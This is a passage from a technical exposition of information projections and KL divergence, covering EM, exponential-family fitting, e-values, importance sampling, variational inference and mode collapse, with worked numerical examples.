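The Pythagorean inequality then gives

−log Pr(condition) ≥ KL(J‖Qⁿ) + n KL(Q‖R)

By Sanov's theorem, a standard result about unlikely samples, −log Pr(condition) is n KL(Q‖R) plus an error that is negligible compared with n. KL(J‖Qⁿ) must therefore be negligible per outcome.

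The second formula also implies that the condition itself has probability at most exp(−n KL(Q‖R)). For 100 fair rolls to average at least 4.5, this bound is about 1 in 55 million. Anyone who saw such an average would have good reason to doubt that the die was fair, but the theorem assumes that it was.

### One distribution, two projections

The I-projection also connects to forward KL. Take the linear set of dice that average 4.5 and the family of all tilted fair dice, one for each t. The tilted dice are an exponential family, and they meet the linear set in exactly one distribution, the projection Q computed above. In general, if a linear set and an exponential family use the same functions fᵢ, and some member of the linear set gives every outcome a positive probability, *Information Theory and Statistics* proves for finitely many outcomes that they meet in a single distribution Q, and that

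KL(P‖S) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖S)

for every P in the linear set and every S in the exponential family.

This identity can be read in two ways. With S fixed, Q is the choice of P that minimises KL(P‖S), so Q is the I-projection of every tilted die onto the linear set. With P fixed, Q is the choice of S that minimises KL(P‖S), so Q is the forward projection of every die that averages 4.5 onto the tilted dice. The strange die that only lands on 4 and 5 has the same forward projection as one that only lands on 3 and 6. (The section on computing the forward projection derives this matching of averages directly.)

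Maximum likelihood is a forward projection of the observed frequencies, so fitting a tilted die to rolls that average 4.5 also gives Q. This is why iterative scaling, an algorithm for I-projections, can compute maximum likelihood estimates. It does so by finding the I-projection of the fair die onto the linear set, not the I-projection of the data onto the model family.

If every observed roll is a six, the likelihood keeps rising as t grows and never reaches a maximum. The tilted dice approach a die that always lands on six, but no finite t gives that die. To cover such cases, Csiszár and Matúš introduced generalised maximum likelihood estimates for exponential families in *Information Projections Revisited* (2003). In *Closures of Exponential Families* (2005), they worked out which limiting distributions must be added to an exponential family to make it closed in variation distance.

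### When the model family is not convex

In machine learning, "I-projection" often means projection onto a parametric family such as the Gaussians, and these families are seldom convex. For example, an equal mixture of two well-separated Gaussians has two peaks, so it isn't a Gaussian. Without convexity, Csiszár's results give no guarantee, and a small example shows that both uniqueness and the inequality can fail.

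Suppose the target R is a pair of coins that land the same way 90% of the time, with probability 0.45 each for two heads and two tails, and 0.05 for each mixed result. The model family is every pair of independent coins. Reverse KL has two minimisers, one where each coin lands heads 75% of the time and one where each does so 25% of the time. Both have a divergence of 0.498 nats. Their midpoint has a divergence of only 0.268 nats, but it is outside the family because its coins agree 62.5% of the time and so are not independent. The uniqueness proof therefore fails, since it requires the midpoint to be in the family. The Pythagorean inequality fails too. If Q is one minimiser and P is the other, KL(P‖R) equals KL(Q‖R), so the inequality would require KL(P‖Q) to be zero, but it is 1.10 nats.

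Forward KL has a single minimiser here, a pair of fair coins, with a divergence of 0.368 nats. Independent pairs (excluding coins that always land the same way) form an exponential family, and forward KL suits such families for the same reason that reverse KL suits convex sets. The relevant property is log-convexity, which means that a set contains the weighted geometric averages of its members, rescaled to sum to one. In *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Watanabe (2023) credit the 2003 paper by Csiszár and Matúš with a Pythagorean inequality for forward projections onto log-convex sets.

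| Which slot varies | Kind of set | What one can rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (reverse KL) | Convex | At most one minimiser, and the Pythagorean inequality |
| First (reverse KL) | Linear | The same, with equality in the usual cases |
| Second (forward KL) | Log-convex, including full exponential families | At most one minimiser with finite divergence, and a Pythagorean inequality |
| Second (forward KL) | Convex | Every local minimum is global, but there may be several minimisers |
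| First (reverse KL) | Parametric family that is not convex | Nothing in general |

Wolfer and Watanabe use the information-geometry terms "e-projection" for the projection onto a linear set and "m-projection" for the projection onto an exponential family.

### EM as two alternating projections

The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm fits a model when part of each observation is missing. Suppose a bag contains two types of coin. Type 1 lands heads 90% of the time and type 2 lands heads 30% of the time, but the share w of type 1 coins is unknown. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, flips it, records only heads or tails and puts it back. Heads come up in 60% of the flips.

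If the record included each coin's type, we could estimate w by counting. EM starts with a guess, say w = 0.2, under which 43% of heads and 3% of tails come from type 1 coins. The E-step applies these percentages to the observed heads and tails and estimates that type 1 coins make up a share of 0.271. The M-step treats the completed record as real data and sets w to 0.271. The next rounds give 0.336 and 0.389, and the sequence approaches 0.5, where the model predicts 60% heads.

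Each step of EM is a projection. The joint distributions over type and result that agree with the observed 60% heads form a linear set. The E-step takes the I-projection of the current model onto this set by scaling the model's probabilities so that heads and tails have their observed frequencies, as in the telephone table. The M-step takes the forward projection of that distribution onto the model family. Csiszár's lecture slides show that the divergence between the current distribution in the linear set and the current model never increases. After each E-step, this divergence equals the forward KL from the observed frequencies to the model's predictions for the observable part. In the coin example, it falls from 0.065 to 0.038 and then 0.019 nats.

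When the model family is convex and closed, this alternation reaches the smallest possible divergence if the first guess gives positive probability to every outcome that the family allows. The coin example meets these conditions for any starting w strictly between 0 and 1, but if w starts at exactly 0, it stays there. Most families that people fit with EM are not convex, so the algorithm can stop at a local minimum. The usual remedy is to run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

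## Computing the forward projection

Minimising forward KL means maximising the average log-probability that the model gives to outcomes from the target, because E_p[log p] is the same for every model. When a sample x₁, …, xₙ stands in for the target, this is maximum likelihood, and the quantity to maximise is the average log-likelihood:

(1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ)

For continuous data, the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to any density is infinite, but the average log-likelihood is finite and can still rank the models. The difficulty of maximising it depends mostly on the family.

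### Exponential families

The members of an exponential family have the form

q_θ(x) = h(x) exp(θ·T(x) − A(θ))

where A(θ) is the logarithm of the sum or integral of h(x)exp(θ·T(x)) and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the forward KL gives

KL(p‖q_θ) = A(θ) − θ·E_p[T] + terms without θ

The gradient of A(θ) is the model's average of T, so the gradient of the forward KL is E_q[T] − E_p[T]. Its second derivatives form the covariance matrix of T under the model. Covariance matrices are positive semidefinite, so the forward KL is convex in θ. Any point where the gradient is zero is therefore a global minimum, and there the model's averages of T equal the target's, which is the moment-matching rule.

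*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the Pythagorean identity to derive the same result without calculus. The identity also shows that the minimiser is unique.

For Poisson distributions, T(x) is x, so the best fit has the target's mean. For Gaussians, T contains the coordinates and their products, so the best fit has the target's mean and covariance, regardless of the target's other properties. For independent coins, T records each coin's result, so the best fit matches each coin's probability of heads. This is why the forward projection of the pair of coins that usually agree was a pair of fair coins.

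Matching the averages does not always give a formula for θ. For the tilted die with an average of 4.5, we can use Newton's method. Each step divides the remaining gap in the average by the variance of T under the current model and adds the result to t. The fair die (t = 0) has an average of 3.5 and a variance of 2.92, so the first step gives t = 0.343. The average there is 4.43 and the variance is 2.38, so the second step gives t = 0.371, which is correct to three decimals. In families with many interacting variables, the model's average of T can be a sum over an enormous number of outcomes, and we usually have to estimate it by sampling from the model.

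### When no member matches

If a coin lands heads ten times out of ten, the likelihood has no maximum, as with the die that showed only sixes. Every finite value of θ, the log-odds of heads, gives a probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1, so the family can approach the observed average of 1 but never reach it. Dymetman proves that a maximum exists when the target's averages lie strictly inside the range of possible averages, provided that the outcomes are countable and A(θ) is finite for every θ.

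The same problem can be hard to spot in larger models. In *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, Geyer (2009) fits a 64-parameter model to a table of counts with 128 cells. The likelihood has no maximum, because 16 of the fitted counts go to zero as some parameters go to infinity, but R's standard fitting function gives no warning. Geyer sets those 16 cells to zero and fits the rest as usual. A 95% interval expresses the remaining uncertainty by including every parameter value that gives the observed pattern of extreme values at least a 5% probability. For the coin, the interval for the probability of heads runs from 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74, to 1.

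The condition on A(θ) matters too, because without it the forward projection can exist but not match the target's mean. The earlier distribution R over the positive integers, with probabilities proportional to 1/x⁴, can be tilted by exp(tx) only for t ≤ 0, since the normalising sum is infinite for t > 0. No tilted version therefore has a mean above R's own, 1.11. If the target has a mean of 2, the gradient is negative at every permitted t, so the minimum is at t = 0 and the forward projection is R itself.

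### Mixtures

If a mixture's components are fixed and only their weights can change, the problem is still convex, because the model's probabilities are linear in the weights and the logarithm is concave. For each component, EM divides the component's probability of an outcome by the whole mixture's, averages this ratio over the target distribution, and multiplies the component's weight by that average. This update moved the share of type 1 coins from 0.2 to 0.271 in the earlier example.

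The problem is no longer convex when the components can move. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of three Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 0, 10 and 100, and the model has the same form with unknown centres. If one model component is near 5 and the other two are near 100, small changes to the centres do not improve the fit. The component near 5 has to cover the target components at 0 and 10, because the other two are too far away to cover either. The average log-likelihood is then about 8.1 nats below its maximum, and this gap grows without limit as the first two target components move further apart, provided the third stays far from both.

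*Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses this construction to refute a conjecture that such mixtures have no bad local maxima when data are unlimited. It also proves that, for some mixtures of M components, EM started from randomly chosen data points reaches a bad solution with probability at least 1 − exp(−cM), where c is a positive constant. Running EM several times and keeping the best result therefore helps little when there are many components.

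Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, show that when the true components are sufficiently separated, the errors in every local optimum are of two kinds: several fitted Gaussians share one true component, or one fitted Gaussian covers several. This holds even if the model has the wrong number of components. It suggests trying to merge fitted components that overlap and split those that are too broad.

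If the variances can also change, the likelihood of a finite sample has no upper limit, because one component can shrink around a single data point, raising the density there indefinitely, while the other components cover the rest. This problem comes from the finite sample, since E_p[log q] can never exceed E_p[log p] for a continuous target with finite entropy. A lower limit on the variances, or a penalty on small ones, is therefore a sensible correction.

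### Convex sets of models

When the set of models is convex, there is a simple test for the forward projection. Suppose q̂ is the projection, and mix in a small share λ of another member Q with density q. The mixture is in the set, so its average log-likelihood cannot be higher than that of q̂. The slope at λ = 0 is E_p[q/q̂] − 1, which therefore cannot be positive. Writing out the average as an integral of pq/q̂ shows that it is also the average of p/q̂ under Q, so

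∫ (p/q̂) dQ ≤ 1 for every Q in the set

The inequality means that mixing a little of any other member into the projection would not improve the fit. Conversely, a member q̂ that satisfies the inequality for every Q is the projection.

Sometimes no member of the set attains the minimum. Li proved in a 1999 thesis that if the smallest possible divergence is finite, every sequence of members whose divergences approach it has the same limit q̂, at least on the outcomes that the target can produce. This limit satisfies the inequality even if it lies outside the set. *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* fills gaps in the proof and gives an example in which q̂ is not a full probability distribution. In the example, the target always produces the number 1, and the set contains every distribution over the positive integers for which 1/x averages ½. Members can give the number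 1 a probability arbitrarily close to ½, but only by moving the remaining probability to larger and larger numbers. That remaining probability disappears in the limit, so the probabilities in q̂ sum to ½.

The same work extends the projection to some cases where every member has an infinite forward KL, by using the differences in log-likelihood between members. For example, for a Cauchy target and mixtures of two Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, the projection is the equal mixture. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2024) defines a projection for any target and any set of distributions.

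### Testing hypotheses with the projection

Li's inequality applies directly to hypothesis testing. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, with an average of at most 1 under every distribution that the hypothesis allows. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%, by Markov's inequality. When the set of models is the null hypothesis and p is a specific alternative, Li's inequality is equivalent to the statement that p/q̂ is an e-value.

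When the smallest divergence is finite, no other e-value has a higher average logarithm under the alternative p than this one, and that average equals the smallest divergence. The logarithm is the natural criterion because e-values from independent experiments multiply, so their logarithms add. A researcher can stop at any time and still keep the 5% guarantee.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin lands heads at most half the time, and the alternative is that it lands heads 70% of the time. The projection is the fair coin. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) gives the general rule for one-sided hypotheses of this kind. Each head multiplies the e-value by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each tail by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the alternative is true, the e-value's logarithm grows by an average of 0.082 nats per flip, so reaching an e-value of 20 takes about 36 flips.

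If the null hypothesis is not convex, we have to project onto the mixtures of its members. Suppose the null says that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the alternative is a fair coin. The two null coins are equally near the alternative, so we can take the 0.3 coin as the nearest single member. Dividing the fair coin's probabilities by its probabilities gives 1.67 for heads and 0.71 for tails. These average 1.38 under the 0.7 coin, so this ratio is not an e-value. The equal mixture of the two coins gives heads half the time, so the correct e-value for a single flip is always 1, and one flip provides no evidence. Several flips together can provide evidence, because the mixture and the fair coin assign different probabilities to sequences of flips.

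Computing the projection can be easy even for a large null hypothesis. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reduces it to solving an equation in one variable. *E-values and sequential power-one tests for monotonicity and unimodality* (2026) solves a maximum likelihood problem to project onto monotone distributions. For mixtures of a general parametric family, Li and Andrew Barron proposed a greedy algorithm. It starts with the best single member and, at step k, mixes in another with weight 2/(k + 1), choosing the member that minimises the mixture's forward KL. Under suitable conditions, the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/k, but each step may require an exhaustive search because the minimisation may not be convex. An approximate projection gives only an approximate e-value. If the projection has an error of δ nats, the e-value's average under the null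 hypothesis can exceed 1 by order √δ, even when the likelihood ratios are bounded.

### Targets without a supply of samples

Forward KL is harder to minimise when the target is an unnormalised density p̃, because its gradient, −E_p[∇ log q], is an average over the distribution being approximated. *Markov Chain Score Ascent* (2022) calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem".

Self-normalised importance sampling draws S outcomes from the current model, gives each a weight of p̃/q, and divides the weights by their total, which cancels the unknown normalising constant of p̃. The weighted average of −∇ log q then estimates the gradient, and a gradient step updates the model.

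The estimate is biased because the total weight is random. With one draw, the normalised weight is always 1 whatever the target is, and the average gradient is zero, so the model has no tendency to move towards the target. More draws reduce the bias. In *Markovian Score Climbing*, Naesseth, Lindsten and Blei (2020) fitted a Gaussian to a skewed target with two draws per step and got a variance that was too small, although people often choose forward KL to avoid such underestimates.

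Their alternative is Markovian score climbing. At each step, it draws S − 1 new outcomes from the model, adds the one kept from the previous step, and computes the weights of all S. It then picks one at random in proportion to its weight, uses it to compute the gradient, and keeps it for the next step. This procedure is a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is the target. Under regularity conditions, the fit converges to a local optimum of forward KL, even with few draws per step. In the skewed example, it recovered the correct mean and variance.

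The better gradient made little difference to prediction. On three classification data sets, the test errors of Markovian score climbing and importance sampling differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, far less than the variation between random splits of the data. Drawing from the prior instead of the current model had a much larger effect, raising the error on one data set from 22.7% to 45.6%. The chain can also take a very long time to reach a mode if the model almost never produces draws near it. Each step generally requires evaluating the whole data set, whereas minimizing reverse KL can use small random subsets.

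If a Markov chain already samples the target well, one can fit a Gaussian without gradients by setting its mean and covariance to those of the samples.

### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation (EP), which Minka introduced in 2001, replaces one hard projection with many easier ones. It applies to targets that are products of factors, such as a prior multiplied by one likelihood term for each observation. EP approximates each factor by a simple function, usually of Gaussian form, and then repeats these steps for each factor in turn:

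1. Divide the current approximation by the factor's simple function.
2. Multiply the result by the exact factor.
3. Find the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as this product.
4. Update the factor's simple function so that the whole approximation equals that Gaussian.

The third step is a forward projection, but its target contains only one exact factor. The others are still approximations, so EP does not minimise the forward KL from the full target.

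A standard Gaussian truncated to [−1, 1] has mean 0 and variance 0.291, so its forward projection onto the Gaussian family is the Gaussian with that mean and variance. If EP treats the two cut-offs as separate factors, it converges to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.350. This variance is 20% too large, even though each local projection is exact.

EP can still work very well. In the classification tests by Naesseth and colleagues, its errors were almost the same as those of Markovian score climbing. But EP takes more derivation for each new model, is hard to implement when the third step has no formula, and may fail to converge.

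### Why importance weights degenerate

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the total divergence between target and model is large, which is common in high dimensions. Suppose the target has 100 independent coordinates, each a standard Gaussian, and the model is the same except that every mean is 0.5 instead of 0. The forward KL is only 0.125 nats per coordinate, but it adds up to 12.5 nats over all 100.

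The weight of a draw is the product of 100 ratios, so its logarithm is a sum of 100 terms. For draws from the model, this sum averages −12.5 with a standard deviation of 5, and a typical weight is about 1 in 268,000. But the average weight must be exactly 1 because the target's probabilities add up to one, so rare draws with enormous weights must supply almost all of the average. These draws look typical of the target, where the log weight averages +12.5. By the exp(KL) rule from *The sample size required in importance sampling*, seeing enough of them takes about exp(12.5) draws, or 268,000. The same rule gives 3 or 4 draws for 10 coordinates and about 10⁵⁴ for 1,000.

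With far fewer draws, normalising the weights hides the problem. A few draws carry nearly all of the weight, and the gradient pulls the model towards them even if none is typical of the target. The estimates can also look stable. For example, the average of the 100 coordinates exceeds 0.056 with probability 29% under the target. But with 1,000 draws, more than 99% of runs would estimate this probability as exactly 100%, because the average exceeds 0.056 in every draw.

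High dimension is a problem only if it makes the total divergence large. Chatterjee and Diaconis, who proved the exp(KL) rule, give an example with random paths across an n-by-n grid in which the divergence grows so slowly that about √n draws are enough. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests reducing the divergence by tempering, which flattens the target and then gradually restores its shape.

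*Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (Mai, Quiroz and Tran, 2026) approximates the posterior over which predictors belong in a linear regression. With d predictors there are 2^d possible subsets, and the approximation treats each predictor's inclusion as independent of the others. The forward projection would match each predictor's exact inclusion probability, the main quantity of interest, even when the inclusions depend on each other in the posterior.

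This method averages N importance weights, each raised to the power 1 − α, and maximises the expected logarithm of the average, rather than minimising forward KL directly. With N = 1, this is equivalent to maximising the ordinary ELBO, which minimises reverse KL. As N grows and α falls towards zero at a suitable rate, the fitted probabilities converge to the exact ones. The error bound shrinks slowly, at order N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many draws.

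Mai and colleagues ran 50 simulations with 30 correlated predictors and 50 with 1,000. On average, all four versions of the method estimated the inclusion probabilities more accurately than the ELBO did. With 1,000 predictors, α stopped at a higher value, which is consistent with more severe weight degeneracy. Reweighting draws from the fitted models improved the estimated inclusion probabilities for every method with 30 predictors. With 1,000, it made the ELBO's estimates worse, and only 16% of the ELBO fits passed a standard check on the reliability of the weights. For the new methods, reweighting reduced the typical error in the probabilities but increased the average KL divergence from the reference probabilities.

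The method also handled 5,000 predictors in 41 to 87 seconds on a laptop, compared with 175 seconds for the ELBO. No suitable reference for the exact inclusion probabilities was available at that size, so the simulations could test whether the method found the right predictors but not whether it came close to the forward projection.

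## Computing the reverse projection

Variational inference is the usual way to compute a reverse projection, and it typically works by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

### The evidence lower bound

For a target p = p̃/Z with an unknown constant Z, reverse KL equals E_q[log q − log p̃] + log Z, as in the earlier comparison of the two directions. Moving the average to the other side gives

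log Z = E_q[log p̃ − log q] + KL(q‖p) = ELBO + KL(q‖p)

The left side is the same for every model, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. The KL is never negative, so the ELBO is at most log Z. In a Bayesian problem, Z is the "evidence", the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

For example, suppose an emergency line gets calls at an unknown hourly rate. The rate has an exponential prior with mean 1, and two calls arrive in the first hour. Let x be the logarithm of the rate. x can take any real value, which avoids the infinite reverse KL that Gaussians had for waiting times. Multiplying the prior density of x by the Poisson probability of two calls gives p̃(x) = ½ exp(3x − 2eˣ). The best Gaussian has an ELBO of −2.107. Here we can also compute Z exactly. It is 1/8, so log Z is −2.079 and the reverse KL is 0.028 nats.

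In most problems we would have only the −2.107, which is enough to rank models but doesn't show how far the best one is from the target. Chen, Nott and Tan (2025), in *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference*, study an alternative that compares the gradients of log q and log p. The constant disappears from these gradients, so the size of the divergence is meaningful. However, a model that misses half the target can still score close to zero, because the target's gradient near one of two well-separated modes is almost the same as if the other mode didn't exist.

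### Two ways to estimate the gradient

The score-function estimator uses the identity

∇ELBO = E_q[(log p̃(x) − log q(x)) ∇log q(x)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Differentiating the log q inside the bracket would add a term E_q[∇log q], but this is zero because the model's probabilities always add up to one. For the same reason, subtracting a constant from the bracket leaves the average unchanged. The unknown log Z is such a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. This estimator needs only values of log p̃ and also works for discrete outcomes.

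The reparameterised estimator needs a differentiable target. It draws noise ξ from a fixed distribution and transforms it into a draw from the model. For a Gaussian, x = m + Lξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise, m is the mean and L is the Cholesky factor, a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal for which LLᵀ is the covariance. Then

ELBO = E_ξ[log p̃(m + Lξ)] + log det L + constant

The gradient for m is the average of ∇ₓ log p̃(x). The gradient for L is the lower triangle of the average of (∇ₓ log p̃(x))ξᵀ, plus 1/Lᵢᵢ on the diagonal. In practice, an average over a few random draws replaces each exact average.

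Which estimator is noisier depends on the details, although the reparameterised one has a reputation for less noise. For the emergency line, at the best Gaussian, the one-draw estimate of the gradient for m has a standard deviation of 3.8 with the score function and 1.9 with reparameterisation. Subtracting the ELBO from the bracket lowers the score-function figure to 1.2, because log p̃ − log q is nearly constant when the fit is good. A correction called "sticking the landing" lowers the reparameterisation figure to 0.7. *Acceleration and its Limits in Gaussian Variational Inference* (Park, Jang and Chen, 2026) includes this correction in its analysis. With many variables, the score function is at a disadvantage because it multiplies each variable's term by the mismatch summed over all of them.

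### Updating one factor at a time

A factorised (or mean-field) model treats the variables as independent, so q(x) = q₁(x₁)q₂(x₂)…q_d(x_d). If we hold every factor fixed except q_j, the ELBO becomes

E_{q_j}[ℓ_j(x_j)] − E_{q_j}[log q_j(x_j)] + constant

where ℓ_j(x_j) is the average of log p̃ over all the other variables. Apart from a constant, this is minus the KL divergence from q_j to the distribution proportional to exp(ℓ_j). The best choice is therefore that distribution:

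log q_j(x_j) = average of log p over the other coordinates + constant

Coordinate ascent applies this update to each factor in turn. No update can lower the ELBO, and *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2012) describes the procedure as guaranteed to find a local optimum.

For the two coins that land the same way 90% of the time, the starting value determines where the updates end. If coin 2 lands heads with probability b in the model, the update sets the log-odds of heads for coin 1 to (2b − 1) log 9. Starting from b = 0.6, successive updates give 0.608 for coin 1, then 0.617 for coin 2, and eventually 0.75 for both. Any start above one half leads to 0.75, and any start below it leads to 0.25. A start at exactly one half stays there, even though two fair coins have a reverse KL of 0.511 nats, which is higher than the 0.498 nats at the two minimisers.

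The order of the updates matters too. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) distinguishes sequential updates, which always use the newest values of the other factors, from parallel ones. Only sequential updates guarantee that the ELBO never falls. If the coins start at 0.9 and 0.1 and we update both at once, they swap sides of 0.5 at every step and gradually settle into alternating between 0.75 and 0.25.

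### Conditions for the best Gaussian

For a Gaussian model with mean m and covariance Σ, the derivative of E_q[log p] is E_q[∇log p] with respect to m and half of E_q[∇²log p] with respect to Σ, where ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). *Fast Second-Order Stochastic Backpropagation for Variational Inference* (2015) attributes these identities to Bonnet and Price. The model's entropy is ½ log det Σ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to Σ is ½Σ⁻¹. Setting the total derivatives to zero gives

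E_q[∇log p] = 0 and Σ⁻¹ = −E_q[∇²log p]

At the best Gaussian, the target's log density has an average slope of zero, and its average curvature equals that of the model's log density. Because q appears on both sides of these conditions, we usually have to solve them iteratively.

The two conditions can be solved by hand for the emergency line. The slope of log p is 3 − 2eˣ, its second derivative is −2eˣ, and the average of eˣ under a Gaussian with mean m and variance v is exp(m + v/2). The first condition gives 2 exp(m + v/2) = 3, and the second then gives v = 1/3, so m = log 1.5 − 1/6, or 0.239. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.230 and a variance of 0.395, so the fit understates the variance, as reverse KL often does.

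The Laplace approximation uses the slope and curvature at a single point, the mode. Here it gives the same variance but a mean of 0.405. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, it fails when the shape at the mode doesn't represent the rest of the distribution. The reverse projection depends less on one point because it averages over q.

### When there is only one minimum

When the target is log-concave, meaning that log p is a concave function, as it is for the emergency line, minus the ELBO is convex in the Gaussian's mean m and Cholesky factor L, so every local minimum is global. For any fixed noise ξ, the point m + Lξ is linear in m and L, so −log p̃(m + Lξ) is convex in them, and so is its average over ξ. The remaining term, −log det L, is also convex because it is minus the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries. Domke (2019), in *Provable Smoothness Guarantees for Black-Box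 Variational Inference*, proves the convexity result for more general families and credits earlier work by Challis and Barber. If the curvature of −log p also stays between two positive limits, the minimiser is unique.

Whether the objective is convex depends on how we parameterize the Gaussian. *Understanding Stochastic Natural Gradient Variational Inference* (2024) gives log-concave examples in which the objective is not convex in the model's first and second moments. A smooth, invertible change of parameters can make a convex objective non-convex, but it cannot create a new minimum. *Natural Gradient VI* (2025) calls this property "hidden convexity" and uses it to analyse an algorithm that works in the moment parameters.

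A convex problem can still be slow or unstable to solve. The term −log det L becomes extremely steep as a variance approaches zero, and Domke shows that plain gradient descent can make huge jumps even with exact gradients. One remedy is to rule out variances below 1/M, where M is an upper bound on the size of the curvature of log p. Domke proves that the best model's variance is at least 1/M in every direction. The amount of computation also depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. With exact Gaussian averages, Park and colleagues' method takes a number of steps proportional to √κ. They also prove that when an algorithm can evaluate the target only at individual points, some log-concave targets require a number of evaluations that grows almost in proportion to κ.

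Without log-concavity, the reverse KL usually has several local minima. *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, fitted a mixture model to images from ten random starting points and reached ten different values of the ELBO.

As with EM, it is reasonable to run the optimiser several times and keep the result with the highest ELBO. If the runs found separate modes, combining the fitted models in a mixture is better. When the models barely overlap, the best mixture weights each in proportion to exp(ELBO). Two runs with ELBOs of −10 and −11 would get weights of 73% and 27%, and the mixture's ELBO would be −9.69.

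### Modes that the family cannot represent

A fitted model can miss modes for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The family may be unable to represent all the modes, so even the exact optimum can omit some. Or the family may contain a model with every mode, but training ends at one that misses some.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that factorised models can fail in the first way. Suppose the target has one component in the lower left of a plane and another in the upper right, with nothing in the other two corners. A factorised model that puts some probability in both components must also put some in the upper left, because its horizontal and vertical positions are independent. The target has no probability there, so the reverse KL is infinite. Any factorised model with a finite reverse KL therefore puts probability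 in only one component.

If the model covers only one component of the target, with weight w, its reverse KL is its divergence from that component plus log(1/w). When both components are factorised, the optimum is the heavier one. Raising one component's weight from 49% to 51% therefore moves the whole approximation from the other component to that one.

Sheng and colleagues extend the result to components that overlap slightly, such as Gaussians, and to more than two components. The result holds for the exact optimum, so a better optimiser cannot help, although changing the model family can. For example, if the components lie on a diagonal, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes them differ in only one coordinate, and a factorised model can then give that coordinate two peaks. Sheng and colleagues fit the rotation together with the model, but leave a general remedy for more than two components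 to future work.

### Modes that training loses

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) study the second kind of failure in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*. Their target is a mixture of two Gaussians with identity covariance, centred at μ and −μ, at distance R from the origin. The model is also a mixture of two such Gaussians, so it can match the target exactly. They analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, and show that with the weights fixed, three numbers describe the motion of the model means: the alignment of each mean with μ, and the alignment of the two means with each other.

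The first mechanism is mean alignment, in which both model components move to the same target mode. It can happen even when the model's weights are fixed at their correct values and its means are already at the right distance from the origin. The target pulls each component towards a mode, while the entropy term pushes the two components apart. This push weakens exponentially with the distance between them, so for large R each component goes to a mode almost independently of the other. If both go to the same mode, they stay there, slightly apart. This collapsed solution is stable only when R exceeds a critical value.

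In high dimensions, random starting means are almost perpendicular to the line between the modes, with alignments of order 1/√d in d dimensions. The boundary between the two modes' regions of attraction is shifted from zero alignment towards the smaller mode by at most order 1/R². When d is at most of order R⁴, the two means have a reasonable chance of starting on opposite sides of this boundary, and restarting with another random seed can work. When d is much larger, both are likely to start on the larger mode's side.

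The second mechanism, vanishing weight, appears when the model's weights can change. Both components start moving towards the same target mode, and once one reaches it, the other's weight starts to shrink. The gradient for a component's mean is proportional to the component's weight, so the second component slows down while it still has to travel to the other mode. For small R it eventually recovers. For larger R the delay grows like exp(R²), which is about 55 at R = 2 and 8,100 at R = 3, so a run can appear to have converged long before it has. Above a critical separation, the component never recovers.

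More expressive models don't remove the problem. Soletskyi and colleagues repeated the test with RealNVP normalizing flows, neural networks that transform simple noise through a series of invertible steps. The flows also collapsed above a critical separation, which fell as the dimension rose. Starting the flow from noise with two modes helped some seeds avoid collapse at all separations in every dimension they tried, up to 128.

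Collapse can also occur when the modes have equal weights. Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, train linear flows to carry one mixture of equally weighted Gaussians onto another. A rotation would do this perfectly, but under reverse KL some runs sent two starting modes to the same target mode and stayed there. Flow matching had no such stable collapse in the linear models, but it trains on samples from the target, which are usually unavailable in variational inference. The time it took to learn a mode was also inversely proportional to the mode's weight, so stopping early could still lose rare modes.

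### Annealing the target

Annealing first fits the model to a flattened target proportional to p^β, where β is between 0 and 1 and 1/β is the temperature. At a high temperature the modes merge. Annealing then gradually raises β to 1, which restores the original target p.

*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) analyses this method for the same kind of two-Gaussian target. In the main experiment, the modes have weights of 80% and 20%, R is 3 and there are 512 dimensions. The model's two components have fixed weights of one half each, but their means and variances can change. The temperature falls geometrically from its starting value to 1 over an annealing time t₀.

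Without annealing, both components collapsed onto the larger mode. Starting them with variances large enough to cover both modes did not help, nor did keeping the variances that large throughout. With annealing, the variances start large too and shrink with a short delay as the temperature falls, but the temperature also multiplies the entropy term in the objective.

While the temperature is above about R², the entropy term dominates. It pushes the means to opposite sides of the origin, and the difference between their alignments with μ then grows exponentially. Below that temperature, the pull of the target dominates, and each mean moves to the mode on its side of the boundary. The means therefore recover both modes only if the difference grows large enough to put them on opposite sides of the boundary before the temperature falls below R².

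This leads to a formula for the probability of collapse, with one constant that Fogliani and colleagues set to match their simulations. For the main experiment it gives:

| Starting temperature | Collapse probability, t₀ = 25 | Collapse probability, t₀ = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 46% | 11% |
| 90 | 17% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 6% |

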